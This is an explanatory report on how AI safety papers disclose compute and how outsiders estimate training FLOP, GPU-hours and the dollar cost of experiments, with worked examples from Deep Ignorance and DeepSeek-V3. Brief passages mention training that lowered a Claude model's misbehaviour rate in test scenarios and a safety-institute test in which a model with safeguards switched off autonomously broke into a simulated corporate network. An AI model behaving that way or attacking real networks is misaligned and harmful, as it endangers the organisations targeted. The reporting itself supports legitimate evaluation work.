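The audit paper also reports some failed runs. In another stage, successful runs took 7.3 GPU-hours and failed runs took 3.5, about a third of the total. Four runs ran out of memory, and a check on the size of the numbers stopped two others. The paper discloses this in one sentence, which is useful to anyone planning to repeat the work. The 458.2 hours, by contrast, cover only runs that produced data for the paper.

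The activation-verbalization paper estimates its GPU-hours by assuming that every experiment worked the first time. It calls the result a generous lower bound and says the researchers "most likely used far more than listed". One group of experiments comes to about 368 GPU-hours, and training a single model to reconstruct text from internal activity took 96 or 192 hours. The table adds up hours on two chips, the A100 and the faster GH200, but the paper also explains which chip did which job, so a reader can separate them.

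*LPS-Bench* reports 672 GPU-hours on four GPUs, which is 168 hours on each, or exactly one week. The authors most likely counted a week's use of the machine instead of adding up logged jobs, which would fit with their statement that they did not record usage for each experiment. If so, the figure is a good guide to how long somebody would need to rent the machine, but not to how much calculation it did, because it includes any time the chips sat idle.

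*ThinkSafe* reports using two GPUs and includes a chart comparing the running time of its method with those of two alternatives. A reader can multiply these times by two to get the GPU-hours for the runs in the chart, but would also need the number of runs behind the other results to get the project's total.

*Decoupled Safety Control* reports running times from a test of how much overhead its method adds when a model is running. These times are evidence that the method is practical, but they may indicate very little about how much compute the research used.

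All three papers answer "Yes" to the checklist question about whether they provide enough compute information to reproduce each experiment. A count of those answers would treat a compute total with stated gaps, a mention of two GPUs with a chart, and an overhead test as equivalent, so anyone doing the count would also have to read the explanations.

### Why closed models leave gaps

Authors chose to leave some of the blanks in the table and could not fill others. The blanks for *Teaching Claude Why* were a choice, since its authors work for the company that owns the models.

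Kutasov and colleagues report training tokens carefully because their comparison between methods depends on them. Training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the test reduced the rate of misbehaviour to about 1%. They got the same improvement with 28 times fewer tokens, 3 million, by training on conversations in which Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma. Readers can follow that comparison without knowing the model's size.

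Outsiders cannot convert the post's token counts into an amount of compute because it gives no sizes for Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the main models in the experiments. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters multiplied by tokens, so a model with 200 billion parameters would need about ten times as much as one with 20 billion for the same text. The token counts are therefore consistent with a very wide range of amounts of compute.

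The token counts also leave out the inference compute used to make the training data. To produce the 3 million tokens, Claude drafted each user's question, reviewed and rewrote it, wrote a first answer, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles in view. The size of the final dataset doesn't include the text that Claude read and discarded along the way. The omitted compute also includes the step that mattered most, the last rewrite. When the researchers skipped it, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

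Anthropic could supply these figures if it wanted to. *LPS-Bench* states that information about the serving hardware was unavailable for the remote models it tested, so it could not report equivalent figures for them.

An API customer would need to know how many parameters the model uses for each token to convert the tokens on a bill into FLOP. Converting them into GPU-hours would also require the type of chip, its utilisation and how many customers were sharing it at the time. The customer can't work out the compute from the amount charged either, because the company sets its own prices and need not base them on the cost of any one request. Even a careful outside author would have to leave these items blank, and a rule requiring everyone to report GPU-hours would lead such authors to guess.

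Developers seldom disclose much about their models. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average overall score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40 out of 100, and that six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for information about their models. The paper concludes that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce.

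Their own proposal would set stricter standards for claims about the most advanced models. One criterion for such a model is training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Training compute is undisclosed for many closed models, so an outside author or reviewer would have to estimate whether the model crosses that threshold. The second criterion therefore works better, because it applies to any paper that reports tests for certain dangerous capabilities, whatever the model's compute.

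Developers of open-weight models disclose more about their compute, but still leave gaps. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at Hugging Face studied the site's 4,000 or so most downloaded models as of May 2026. They searched each model's description, and any linked paper or code, for signs of the chips used in training. They found none for more than 40% of the models.

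Even that may overstate how much developers disclose. The search was for the chip's maker, so a developer could be counted without giving the number of chips or the running time. It also treated any use of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, as strong evidence of Nvidia training hardware, but instructions for running a finished model often mention CUDA too. Some of the 1,581 models that the search linked to Nvidia may therefore have come with no information about training.

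This gap in open-weight models has a limited effect on most safety researchers, because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters and measure the compute needed to fine-tune or run it. They can also check the result without repeating the original training. The gap does matter when a paper studies pretraining itself, as *Deep Ignorance* does.

For closed models, Ríos and colleagues use Epoch AI's database of notable models, which lists the training hardware for only 38% of its closed models. Public sources link both Anthropic and OpenAI to chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but neither company discloses which chips it used for which model.

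Undisclosed hardware can also affect a safety experiment's results. Computers round floating-point additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer, and different chips add them in different orders. Ríos and colleagues cite research in which these differences built up until accuracy varied by up to 9%, partly because of the hardware. In another test they cite, the open-weight model GLM-4.6 scored anywhere from about 0% to 85% on the same science questions, depending on which company ran it. A score near zero is more likely to come from a faulty set-up than from an unusual chip, but a customer sees only the answers and can't tell which caused it.

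Outside authors can still record which company ran the model, the exact version and the date. Evertz and colleagues consider such version details essential, and the developer only has to provide a version label.

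## How do outsiders estimate the compute behind a published experiment?

Outsiders can estimate compute by counting the operations a model of a given size needs to process a given amount of text, or by multiplying the speed of the chips by how long they ran. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues explained both methods in Epoch AI's 2022 guide. The European Commission (2025) lets companies covered by the EU's AI Act use either method if they judge the result to be accurate to within 30%.

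### Counting operations

A language model processes text in a forward pass, which multiplies numbers by the model's parameters and adds up the results. Each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or two floating-point operations (FLOP). Running D tokens through a model with N parameters therefore takes about 2ND FLOP.

In training, a backward pass follows, in which the software works out how to adjust the parameters. For each layer of the model, it calculates how the error would change if the layer's parameters changed. It also calculates how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, because it needs that result to continue to the layer before. Each of these calculations takes about as much work as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4ND. The total training compute, C, is then

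C ≈ 2ND + 4ND = 6ND

This formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. For these models, N should be the number of active parameters, which are the ones the model uses to process a given token.

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* multiplies 6 by 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens to get about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give an answer 18 times as high. That can't be right, because DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have had to run at about four times the peak speed that Epoch AI assumes for them.

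The formula also leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. That computation grows with the length of the text, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ using a detailed count, a difference of about 6%. The study recommends a more detailed formula if training ever moves mainly to texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

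Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Epoch AI doubles those papers' counts because chip makers normally count two operations when they state a chip's speed.

### Counting hardware

The hardware method uses the formula from the discussion of GPU disclosures: number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, applies it to Image GPT, an image-generating model from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days. The calculation is

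2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI reported only the type of chip and the number of chip-days. Epoch AI looked up the chip's peak speed, guessed the number format from the date and the type of company, and assumed 30% utilisation.

Because of that last assumption, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information. Communications of the ACM also considers the operation count generally more accurate, but notes that hardware time is often easier to establish for complicated models. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators because it works for any training technique and requires companies to reveal less about their models. Readers of a safety paper can rarely choose between the methods, since they have to work with whatever the paper reports.

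If a paper has enough information for both methods, it's worth using both. Epoch AI did this for a few models, and the two results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. In 2022 it also tested software tools that measure operations directly, but none could reliably measure a full training run.

### A worked example: "Deep Ignorance"

*Deep Ignorance* is a good test case because O'Brien and colleagues disclosed enough for a reader to estimate the compute and then check the estimate. The first step is to check the inputs.

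The model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which is the number of values it uses to represent each token. A standard layer of this type has about 12 × width² parameters, so 32 layers have about 6.44 billion. The tables that turn tokens into numbers and back add about 0.41 billion. The total is about 6.86 billion, which O'Brien and colleagues round to 6.9 billion.

Each model trained for 119,209 steps, then for another 11,921 steps on a richer mixture of text. Each step used a batch of 4,194,304 tokens, so the total is 550 billion tokens, as the paper states. Papers often give batch size as a number of text sequences instead, and the reader then has to multiply by the sequence length, which was 2,048 tokens here.

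With both inputs confirmed, the operation count is

C ≈ 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (550 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

To convert this into GPU-hours, a reader divides by the chip's peak speed, the utilisation and the 3,600 seconds in an hour. The peak speed of an H100 in the relevant number format is 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s. The utilisation has to be assumed, so it makes sense to try several values:

| Assumed utilisation | H100-hours | Days on 128 chips |
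|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12,800 | 4.2 |
| 40% | 16,000 | 5.2 |
| 25% | 25,600 | 8.3 |

O'Brien and colleagues report about 15,632 GPU-hours, so the estimate that assumes 40% utilisation is only about 2% too high. But they also report 56% utilisation, and using that figure with 6ND gives about 11,400 GPU-hours, which is 27% too low.

The mismatch arises because the software saved memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass, which adds roughly one more forward pass, or 2ND. O'Brien and colleagues put the total at 8.32ND, or 3.14 × 10²² FLOP, and their 56% utilisation includes the repeated work. If only the 6ND of necessary work counts, the same 15,632 hours imply 41% utilisation. Assuming 40% utilisation therefore works well with 6ND, and 56% works well with 8.32ND, but mixing the pairs gives the wrong answer.

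The 8.32 also holds up. The repeated forward pass brings the multiplier from 6 to 8. By Epoch AI's formula for attention, that step adds about 0.6 for a model of this shape. The table that turns tokens into numbers counts towards N but needs almost no arithmetic, which takes off about 0.2. The result is about 8.4. (In the same appendix, O'Brien and colleagues put the backward pass at 2ND, but this must be a slip, since their total of 6ND requires 4ND.)

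The chips performed 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, of which the model required 2.3 × 10²². Which figure to use depends on the purpose. Under the European Commission's guidelines, companies need not count calculations repeated to save memory.

These figures are for one model. Some of the six models share a first stage, so the list of released models implies four first stages of 500 billion tokens and six second stages of 50 billion. That makes 2.3 trillion tokens, or about 65,000 GPU-hours at the reported speed. Multiplying the hours for one model by six would count the shared stages more than once and give almost 94,000. Neither total includes failed runs or the extra training for two further models that learned from deliberately corrupted biology text.

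### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other experiments

Most safety experiments don't pretrain a model, but outsiders can use the same reasoning about forward and backward passes to derive a compute formula for each common type of experiment.

| Experiment | Approximate compute in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 6ND |
| Training a few added parameters while the rest stay fixed | 4ND |
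| Reinforcement learning | 2N per token generated, plus 6N per token used in an update |
| Training a sparse autoencoder | 12dFD, plus the cost of recording the model's activity |
| Inference | 2N per token read or written |

In the longest attacks on their filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 300 million tokens. Updating all 6.9 billion parameters in an attack of that length would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or around nine H100-hours at 40% utilisation.

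To save memory, researchers often leave the original model unchanged and train a small number of added parameters, called adapters. O'Brien and colleagues did this for one of the rival safeguards they tested. Running the text forward through the whole model still takes 2ND FLOP, and passing the error signal back through it takes another 2ND. The software can skip only the calculation of how the original parameters should change, so Erben and colleagues count four FLOP per token for each fixed parameter instead of six.

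N is still the size of the whole model in this formula. Adapters often have less than 1% as many parameters as the model, so a reader who used their size instead could easily get an estimate a hundred times too low. Adapters greatly reduce memory use but reduce compute by only about a third. The compute saving is larger if all the adapters are in the later layers, because the backward pass can stop at the earliest adapter. Total compute then falls between 2ND and 4ND.

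In reinforcement learning, generating an answer takes 2N per token, and updating the model on that answer takes the usual 6N. If the model learns from every answer once, the total is about 8N per token. Answers that the researchers generate and discard cost only the 2N. To find the number of tokens, a reader needs

training steps × questions per step × answers per question × average answer length

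Papers often leave out at least one of these.

Running a large model can take more compute than training the sparse autoencoder used to study it, because the autoencoder is so small. Suppose the model's activity at the chosen layer is a list of d numbers per token, and the autoencoder has F features. The autoencoder needs d × F parameters to turn the activity into features and another d × F to turn the features back into activity, or 2dF in total. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so training on D tokens takes about 12dFD operations.

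For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, d is 2,304. With 50 million tokens and, say, 16,384 features, training takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Recording the activity takes a forward pass through roughly the first half of the model, or about 1 billion parameters, which comes to 1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than four times as much as the training. Together they would occupy an H100 for about five minutes at 40% utilisation, though such a small job might run less efficiently. If a researcher trained 20 autoencoders on the same recording, training would take far more compute than recording.

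Outsiders can also use the inference formula in reverse to check whether a reported compute figure is plausible. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, label about 75,000 documents, and they report 4.45 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for what appears to be this job. Dividing by 2N gives about 318 million tokens, or 4,200 per document, which is believable for a web document plus instructions.

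### Filling in missing information

**Training tokens.** Readers can usually calculate the number of training tokens by multiplying the batch size, the number of steps and the sequence length, as in the worked example. The batch size should be the effective one, which is the number of examples the model processes before each update. O'Brien and colleagues trained their document classifier on batches of four examples but updated it only after every 16 batches, so the effective batch size was 64. Using four instead would make the token estimate 16 times too low.

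If a paper gives only the size of its dataset, outsiders need to multiply that by the number of times the model went through it. One model in the European Commission's worked examples went through 61 billion tokens of text 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

**Model size.** When a paper names its open-weight base model, outsiders can easily look up the model's size, which is often part of its name, but mistakes are still possible. O'Brien and colleagues attribute 1.33 × 10²⁰ FLOP of text generation to the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in their table of filtering compute, but they name an 8-billion-parameter model when describing how they rewrote documents for the classifier. If both passages describe the same job and the smaller model did it, the job would have taken about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the reported total for filtering would fall by about half.

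When a paper doesn't name the chip it used, Epoch AI guesses from the year and the institution. Google, for example, would probably have used its own chips, called TPUs. When there is no such clue, Epoch AI's 2022 guide recommends using the average speed of the chips in other papers from the same year.

The number format is harder to guess than the chip and can matter more. In the guide's figures for 2021, chips have an average peak speed of 366 × 10¹² FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 65 × 10¹² with 32-bit numbers, a nearly sixfold difference. Large companies usually choose the faster format because it saves them money. Academic practice was less predictable, at least in 2022. Epoch AI asked a few PhD students, and most said they made no active effort to optimise their training runs.

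If neither a model's size nor its hardware is known, Epoch AI can roughly estimate its training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to benchmark score for models with known training compute, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the unknown model's score. It repeats this for many benchmarks and, where possible, adds what it knows about the developer's chips. The method works best when the known models were trained about as efficiently as the unknown one.

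For a safety experiment, estimating compute from test scores can at best give the compute behind the base model. It can also mislead if the experiment deliberately changes what the model knows. On a biology test designed to be hard to guess, the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model scored 43%, and four filtered models scored between 34% and 37%. All five had processed 550 billion tokens. An estimate from this test would suggest that the filtered models took less compute, although their average scores on general tests were within two percentage points of the unfiltered model's.

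### How accurate are these estimates?

Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a database of more than 3,500 models, has a confidence label for each record. The documentation defines the labels as 90% confidence intervals:

| Label | True value probably within a factor of | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reported the figure, or only the utilisation is uncertain |
| Likely | 10 | Another important input is ambiguous |
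| Speculative | 31 | Running time and hardware are mostly guesses |

Epoch AI also cites MedBERT, a medical language model, as an ambiguous case. Its developers trained it on one V100 for a week but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits. These details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI labels its GPT-4 estimate "Speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports about the model's hardware and training time.

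These ranges are wide. A "Confident" estimate of 16,000 GPU-hours would mean the true figure is probably between about 5,300 and 48,000. The label also reflects the least certain of the model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so it may make the compute figure look less certain than it is.

Outsiders can rarely check their estimates against a figure disclosed later, but they can for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning. In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated the compute for the first round of reinforcement learning, which produced R1-Zero. DeepSeek's paper showed about 8,000 training steps and answers that averaged about 4,000 tokens. It did not include the number of questions per step or answers per question, so Epoch AI assumed 1,024 questions and 64 answers to each, based on DeepSeek's earlier work. Multiplying these four numbers gives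 about 2 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI used 8 FLOP per active parameter per token and arrived at 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Attention takes an unusual amount of compute in this model, so Epoch AI counted 4 of the 8 for generation and 4 for the backward pass, with no second forward pass. At the 23% utilisation Epoch AI had calculated for DeepSeek-V3, the full computation would take about 490,000 GPU-hours.

*DeepSeek R1*, an online summary of the model's training, reports that R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, so the estimate for R1-Zero was almost five times too high. Epoch AI estimated that the whole process of turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million, which corresponds to 500,000 GPU-hours at its price of $2 an hour. The reported total is 147,000, so that estimate was 3.4 times too high, which would fall just outside the "Confident" range.

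The error in FLOP was probably larger than the error in GPU-hours. At the peak speed Epoch AI assumed, 101,000 GPU-hours with perfect utilisation would produce 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than the estimate. Real utilisation in reinforcement learning is far lower, because generating text uses chips inefficiently. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. At 10%, the compute for R1-Zero would be about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, or one-eleventh of Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI had named the number of questions and answers per step as its biggest uncertainty, but it suggested that the figure might be too high by only a factor of two.

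Utilisation is a common source of error in pretraining estimates too. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical for large training runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60%. Denain and Wu use 15% to 35% for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The 2022 Epoch AI guide cites an estimate of 10% for projects that make little effort to optimise, and many small safety experiments may be closer to that. A reader who assumed 40% when actual utilisation was 10% would underestimate the GPU-hours by a factor of four.

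Even an official estimate can look doubtful when checked with the other method. The European Commission estimates that a 1-billion-parameter language model used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, based on 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. By the 6ND formula, that much compute would train a model of this size on about 108 trillion tokens, but the highest token count among the Commission's other examples is 36 trillion. Either the utilisation was far below 50% or the hours included work other than ordinary training.

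When several inputs are uncertain, multiplying their worst cases together exaggerates the total uncertainty. If two independent inputs could each be off in either direction, by factors of *a* and *b*, the combined factor is roughly

exp(√((ln *a*)² + (ln *b*)²))

If an unknown number format could change an estimate by a factor of four and utilisation is uncertain by a factor of two, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 4.7 rather than eight, provided the two errors are unrelated. Ten runs on the same cluster, however, probably share the same utilisation, so a wrong guess shifts all ten estimates in the same direction, and adding more runs does not average out the error. Denain and Wu account for this in their simulations by applying each sampled utilisation value to every model.

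For a dense model with known parameter and token counts, the FLOP estimate is usually accurate to within tens of per cent, and most of the uncertainty in GPU-hours comes from utilisation. Estimates for reinforcement learning are much less reliable unless the paper reports how much text the model generated. None of the formulas can account for runs that the paper doesn't mention.

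## How is compute converted into money, and what do published cost figures leave out?

Outsiders usually convert compute into money by multiplying GPU-hours by the chip's hourly rental price. If the developer owns its chips, outsiders can instead add the value the chips lost during the experiment to the cost of electricity. For an experiment run through an API, they multiply tokens by the price per token. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to choose the right price and find out which work the hours or tokens cover.

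### Renting the chips

At 40% utilisation, the estimate for one *Deep Ignorance* model came to about 16,000 H100-hours. The cost depends on when the researchers rent the GPUs and on what terms.

SemiAnalysis and EconoTimes track contract and market prices. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) estimates the cost of other groups' training runs using the 28 April 2026 rate at Runpod, a GPU rental company. IntuitionLabs checked several providers' own price lists on 10 October 2026.

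| Type of price | Per H100-hour | 16,000 hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $27,200 | SemiAnalysis |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $37,600 | SemiAnalysis |
| Runpod, on demand, April 2026 | $2.49 | $39,840 | *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* |
| Index of actual transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | $43,840 | EconoTimes |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $56,480 | EconoTimes |
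| Runpod and Lambda list prices, October 2026 | $3.99 | $63,840 | IntuitionLabs |
| Amazon, prepaid block, October 2026 | $5.97 | $95,520 | IntuitionLabs |
| Amazon, on demand, October 2026 | $6.88 | $110,080 | IntuitionLabs |

The highest price is four times the lowest, and prices from October 2026 alone differ by a factor of up to 2.5. Runpod's list price for one type of H100 rose from $3.29 to $3.99 between August and October 2026, which added about $11,000 to the cost of this run. Anyone who budgeted for a repeat at a late-2025 price would have run short of money, though people tend to assume that computing gets cheaper with time.

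The one-year contract price is also unavailable to most people who want to repeat a single run. The run needs 128 chips for about five days, but renting them for a year at $2.35 an hour each costs $2.6 million. The low rate therefore only helps a group that can use the chips for the other 51 weeks. A reasonable estimate for a one-off repeat in late 2026 is $44,000 to $64,000, though Amazon would charge around $100,000.

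Costs are hard to compare later if a paper gives them only in dollars. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* avoids most of this problem by stating the date, provider and hourly rate, and by marking each cost as measured or estimated. For an earlier project, DeepScaleR, it keeps the developers' own figures of 3,800 hours on A100 chips and about $4,500. That works out to about $1.18 an hour, a price from a different time, but readers can correct for this because the paper includes the hours.

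### Owning the chips

Large developers often own their chips or have private deals with cloud companies, so public rental prices can overstate what they pay. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) set out the standard way to estimate an owner's cost. They amortise the hardware, spreading its purchase price over its life, and charge each training run for the value the chips lose during the run.

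They start with the price of the chip. Based on the prices of complete servers, they multiply by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and then by 1.23 for the network that connects the servers. They assume that this hardware loses value at the rate at which new chips improve on old ones, or 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. If *t* is the hardware's age in years when training starts, the formulas are

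value at start = purchase cost × e^(−0.32*t*)

cost of run = value at start × 0.32 × chip-hours / 8,760

The 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Hardware that is a year old when training starts has kept about 72% of its value.

Suppose an H100 costs $25,000, or about $50,000 with its share of the server and network. 16,000 hours use up about $29,000 of its value if the hardware is new, or about $15,000 if it is two years old. Electricity adds only about $1,000, or slightly more with the rest of the server included, assuming 600 watts per chip, a quarter more for cooling and power distribution, and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

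These figures are well below most of the rental prices, as expected. Across the frontier models that Cottier and colleagues studied, estimates based on cloud prices were on average about twice as high as amortised ones.

The assumption about lost value looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2024. According to the formula, a two-year-old H100 has lost almost half its value, but rents for H100s have been rising. An owner who could have rented the chips out at $2.74 an hour gave up $44,000 by using them for the experiment, whatever the accounts show. The amortised figure is still useful for estimating what a past run cost the company that ran it, but it is a poor guide to what anyone else would have to pay.

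Cottier and colleagues could check their method against only two models whose developers had published both the resources used and the cost. For OPT-175B, a language model from Meta, the training log gives 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour for the whole cluster, or $1.98 million. The cloud estimate was $1.5 million, about 25% too low, and the amortised estimate was $700,000, about 65% too low. For BLOOM, a model built by an international research collaboration, they had to infer the true cost of the final run, about $1.2 million, from a grant of about €3 million and the run's share of the project's energy. The cloud estimate was $2 million, and the amortised estimate was $800,000 to $900,000.

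Two models are too few to show which method is better. Cottier and colleagues consider their amortised estimates for GPU-trained models accurate to within a factor of three or four, and the number of chip-hours is one of the main sources of error.

The amortised cost of a training run is much lower than the upfront cost of the hardware. "The rising costs of training frontier AI models" estimates that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million in lost hardware value and energy, but that the hardware cost $800 million to buy.

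### Paying by the token

For an experiment run through an API, the cost is

input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Suppose a safety test has 1,000 prompts of 2,000 tokens each, and the researchers sample ten 1,000-token answers to each prompt. That makes 10,000 requests, with 20 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, the answers would cost $700.

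Researchers then have to grade 10,000 answers, and they often use another model to do it. Suppose the grading model reads the prompt, the answer and 500 tokens of instructions, then writes a 200-token verdict. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens at the time.

| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 20 million | $10 | $200 |
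| Answers | 10 million | $50 | $500 |
| Text the grader reads | 35 million | $4 | $140 |
| Grader's verdicts | 2 million | $20 | $40 |
| Total | | | $880 |

Grading adds about a quarter to the bill. If GPT-6 Astra did the grading too, the total would be $1,150.

Providers normally charge the output price for a model's reasoning tokens, even if the customer never sees them. If reasoning raised the output from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per request, the output alone would cost $5,000.

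Caching can lower the bill, because providers charge less for text that they have recently processed and stored. For GPT-6 Astra, storing a prompt costs 25% more than the normal input price, and reading it back costs 90% less. If the researchers send each prompt ten times and nine of the requests use the stored copy, the prompts cost $43 instead of $200.

A model with a higher price per token isn't always more expensive to use. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it needed only a third as many tokens on Artificial Analysis' coding index, so the two cost about the same at their highest effort settings. On the firm's general index, the token savings didn't offset the higher price. Researchers who switch models mid-project therefore need to run a small sample before they can predict the new bill.

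### What real evaluations have cost

Published cost figures range from about a dollar to tens of thousands of dollars, mainly because some cover a single run and others a whole study. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project led by researchers at Princeton University, tested nine models on nine sets of tasks for AI agents. Its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each.

A single long task can cost much more than that. In the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models had to break into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per attempt was $168. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of compute. If the mean cost was close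 to the median, the 12 attempts cost about $2,000 in total.

At $168 an attempt, running the model cost little for a result with such serious implications, but that figure leaves out most of what the test required. The institute built the network as one of a series of harder tests, in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It also paid for runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, all of which failed. Another group could make an attempt for $168 only if it already had the network and access to a version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

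In the institute's tests on other simulated networks, the most expensive model cost about 70 times as much as the cheapest for the same number of tokens. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* puts the cost of a 100-million-token test at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

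Even the $85 works out at only 85 cents per million tokens, probably because an agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, so most of the 100 million tokens were input the provider had already stored. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, 100 million tokens would cost $100 if they were all stored input, $1,000 if all new input and $5,000 if all output. A paper that gives only a token total therefore leaves the cost uncertain by a factor of up to 50. Separate totals for new input, stored input and output would remove that uncertainty.

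### The DeepSeek-V3 figure

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of a cost figure that people took to cover more than it did. Many readers came away with the idea that a Chinese company had built a leading model for less than $6 million. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek broke the figure down as follows, assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
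| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (instruction-following and reasoning) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a general formula for training compute to estimate about 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10% below DeepSeek's figure. But its cost estimate of $2.9 million is about half of DeepSeek's, because it assumes a price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour.

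The dollar figure is also hypothetical. DeepSeek multiplied the hours by an assumed rent, although it trained the model on what it calls "our cluster" of 2,048 H800s. If each chip cost $50,000 including its share of the server and network, as in the H100 example, a cluster of that size would cost about $100 million to buy.

DeepSeek said the total covers only the "official training" of the model and leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component to see how much it matters.) The introduction includes this caveat, but the abstract omits it and gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for the model's "full training".

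In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) objected that the $6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 also left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek had used R1, a stronger model, to improve V3 through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Casper and his coauthors concluded that the actual cost behind V3 was "much greater" than the reported figure.

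They are right that the figure omits the cost of training R1. DeepSeek's report confirms that an internal R1 model generated V3's reasoning data, and that this kind of data raised an earlier model's score on a set of maths problems from 74.6% to 83.2%. The post-training line can't include that cost, because it covers only 5,000 GPU-hours, less than two and a half hours on the full cluster, and R1-Zero alone took 101,000.

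But the omission of R1's training cost looks small. Casper and colleagues noted that DeepSeek had not reported this cost, but DeepSeek has since published it. *DeepSeek R1* reports 147,000 GPU-hours, which come to $294,000 at the same assumed rent. R1 started from the pretrained version of V3, so the V3 total already includes its pretraining. Adding R1's additional training brings the total to $5.87 million, still under $6 million.

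That sum has some gaps. The internal model that taught V3 may not have been the R1 that DeepSeek released, and may have cost a different amount. DeepSeek also tested its R1 methods on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model using A100 chips, and the R1 cost table omits that work. The V3 report describes training separate expert models for subjects such as mathematics and programming, but doesn't make clear whether the 5,000 hours include them. Even if the internal model had taken five times as much compute as the released R1, it would have added only about $1.5 million.

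The criticism is accurate about what DeepSeek left out. The teacher model alone does not support the claim that the true cost was much greater, but the earlier research and ablations could easily support it. DeepSeek had openly excluded that work, though Casper and colleagues do not mention this when they discuss the figure. They also describe the $6 million as V3's "direct development costs", which is broader than what DeepSeek claimed.

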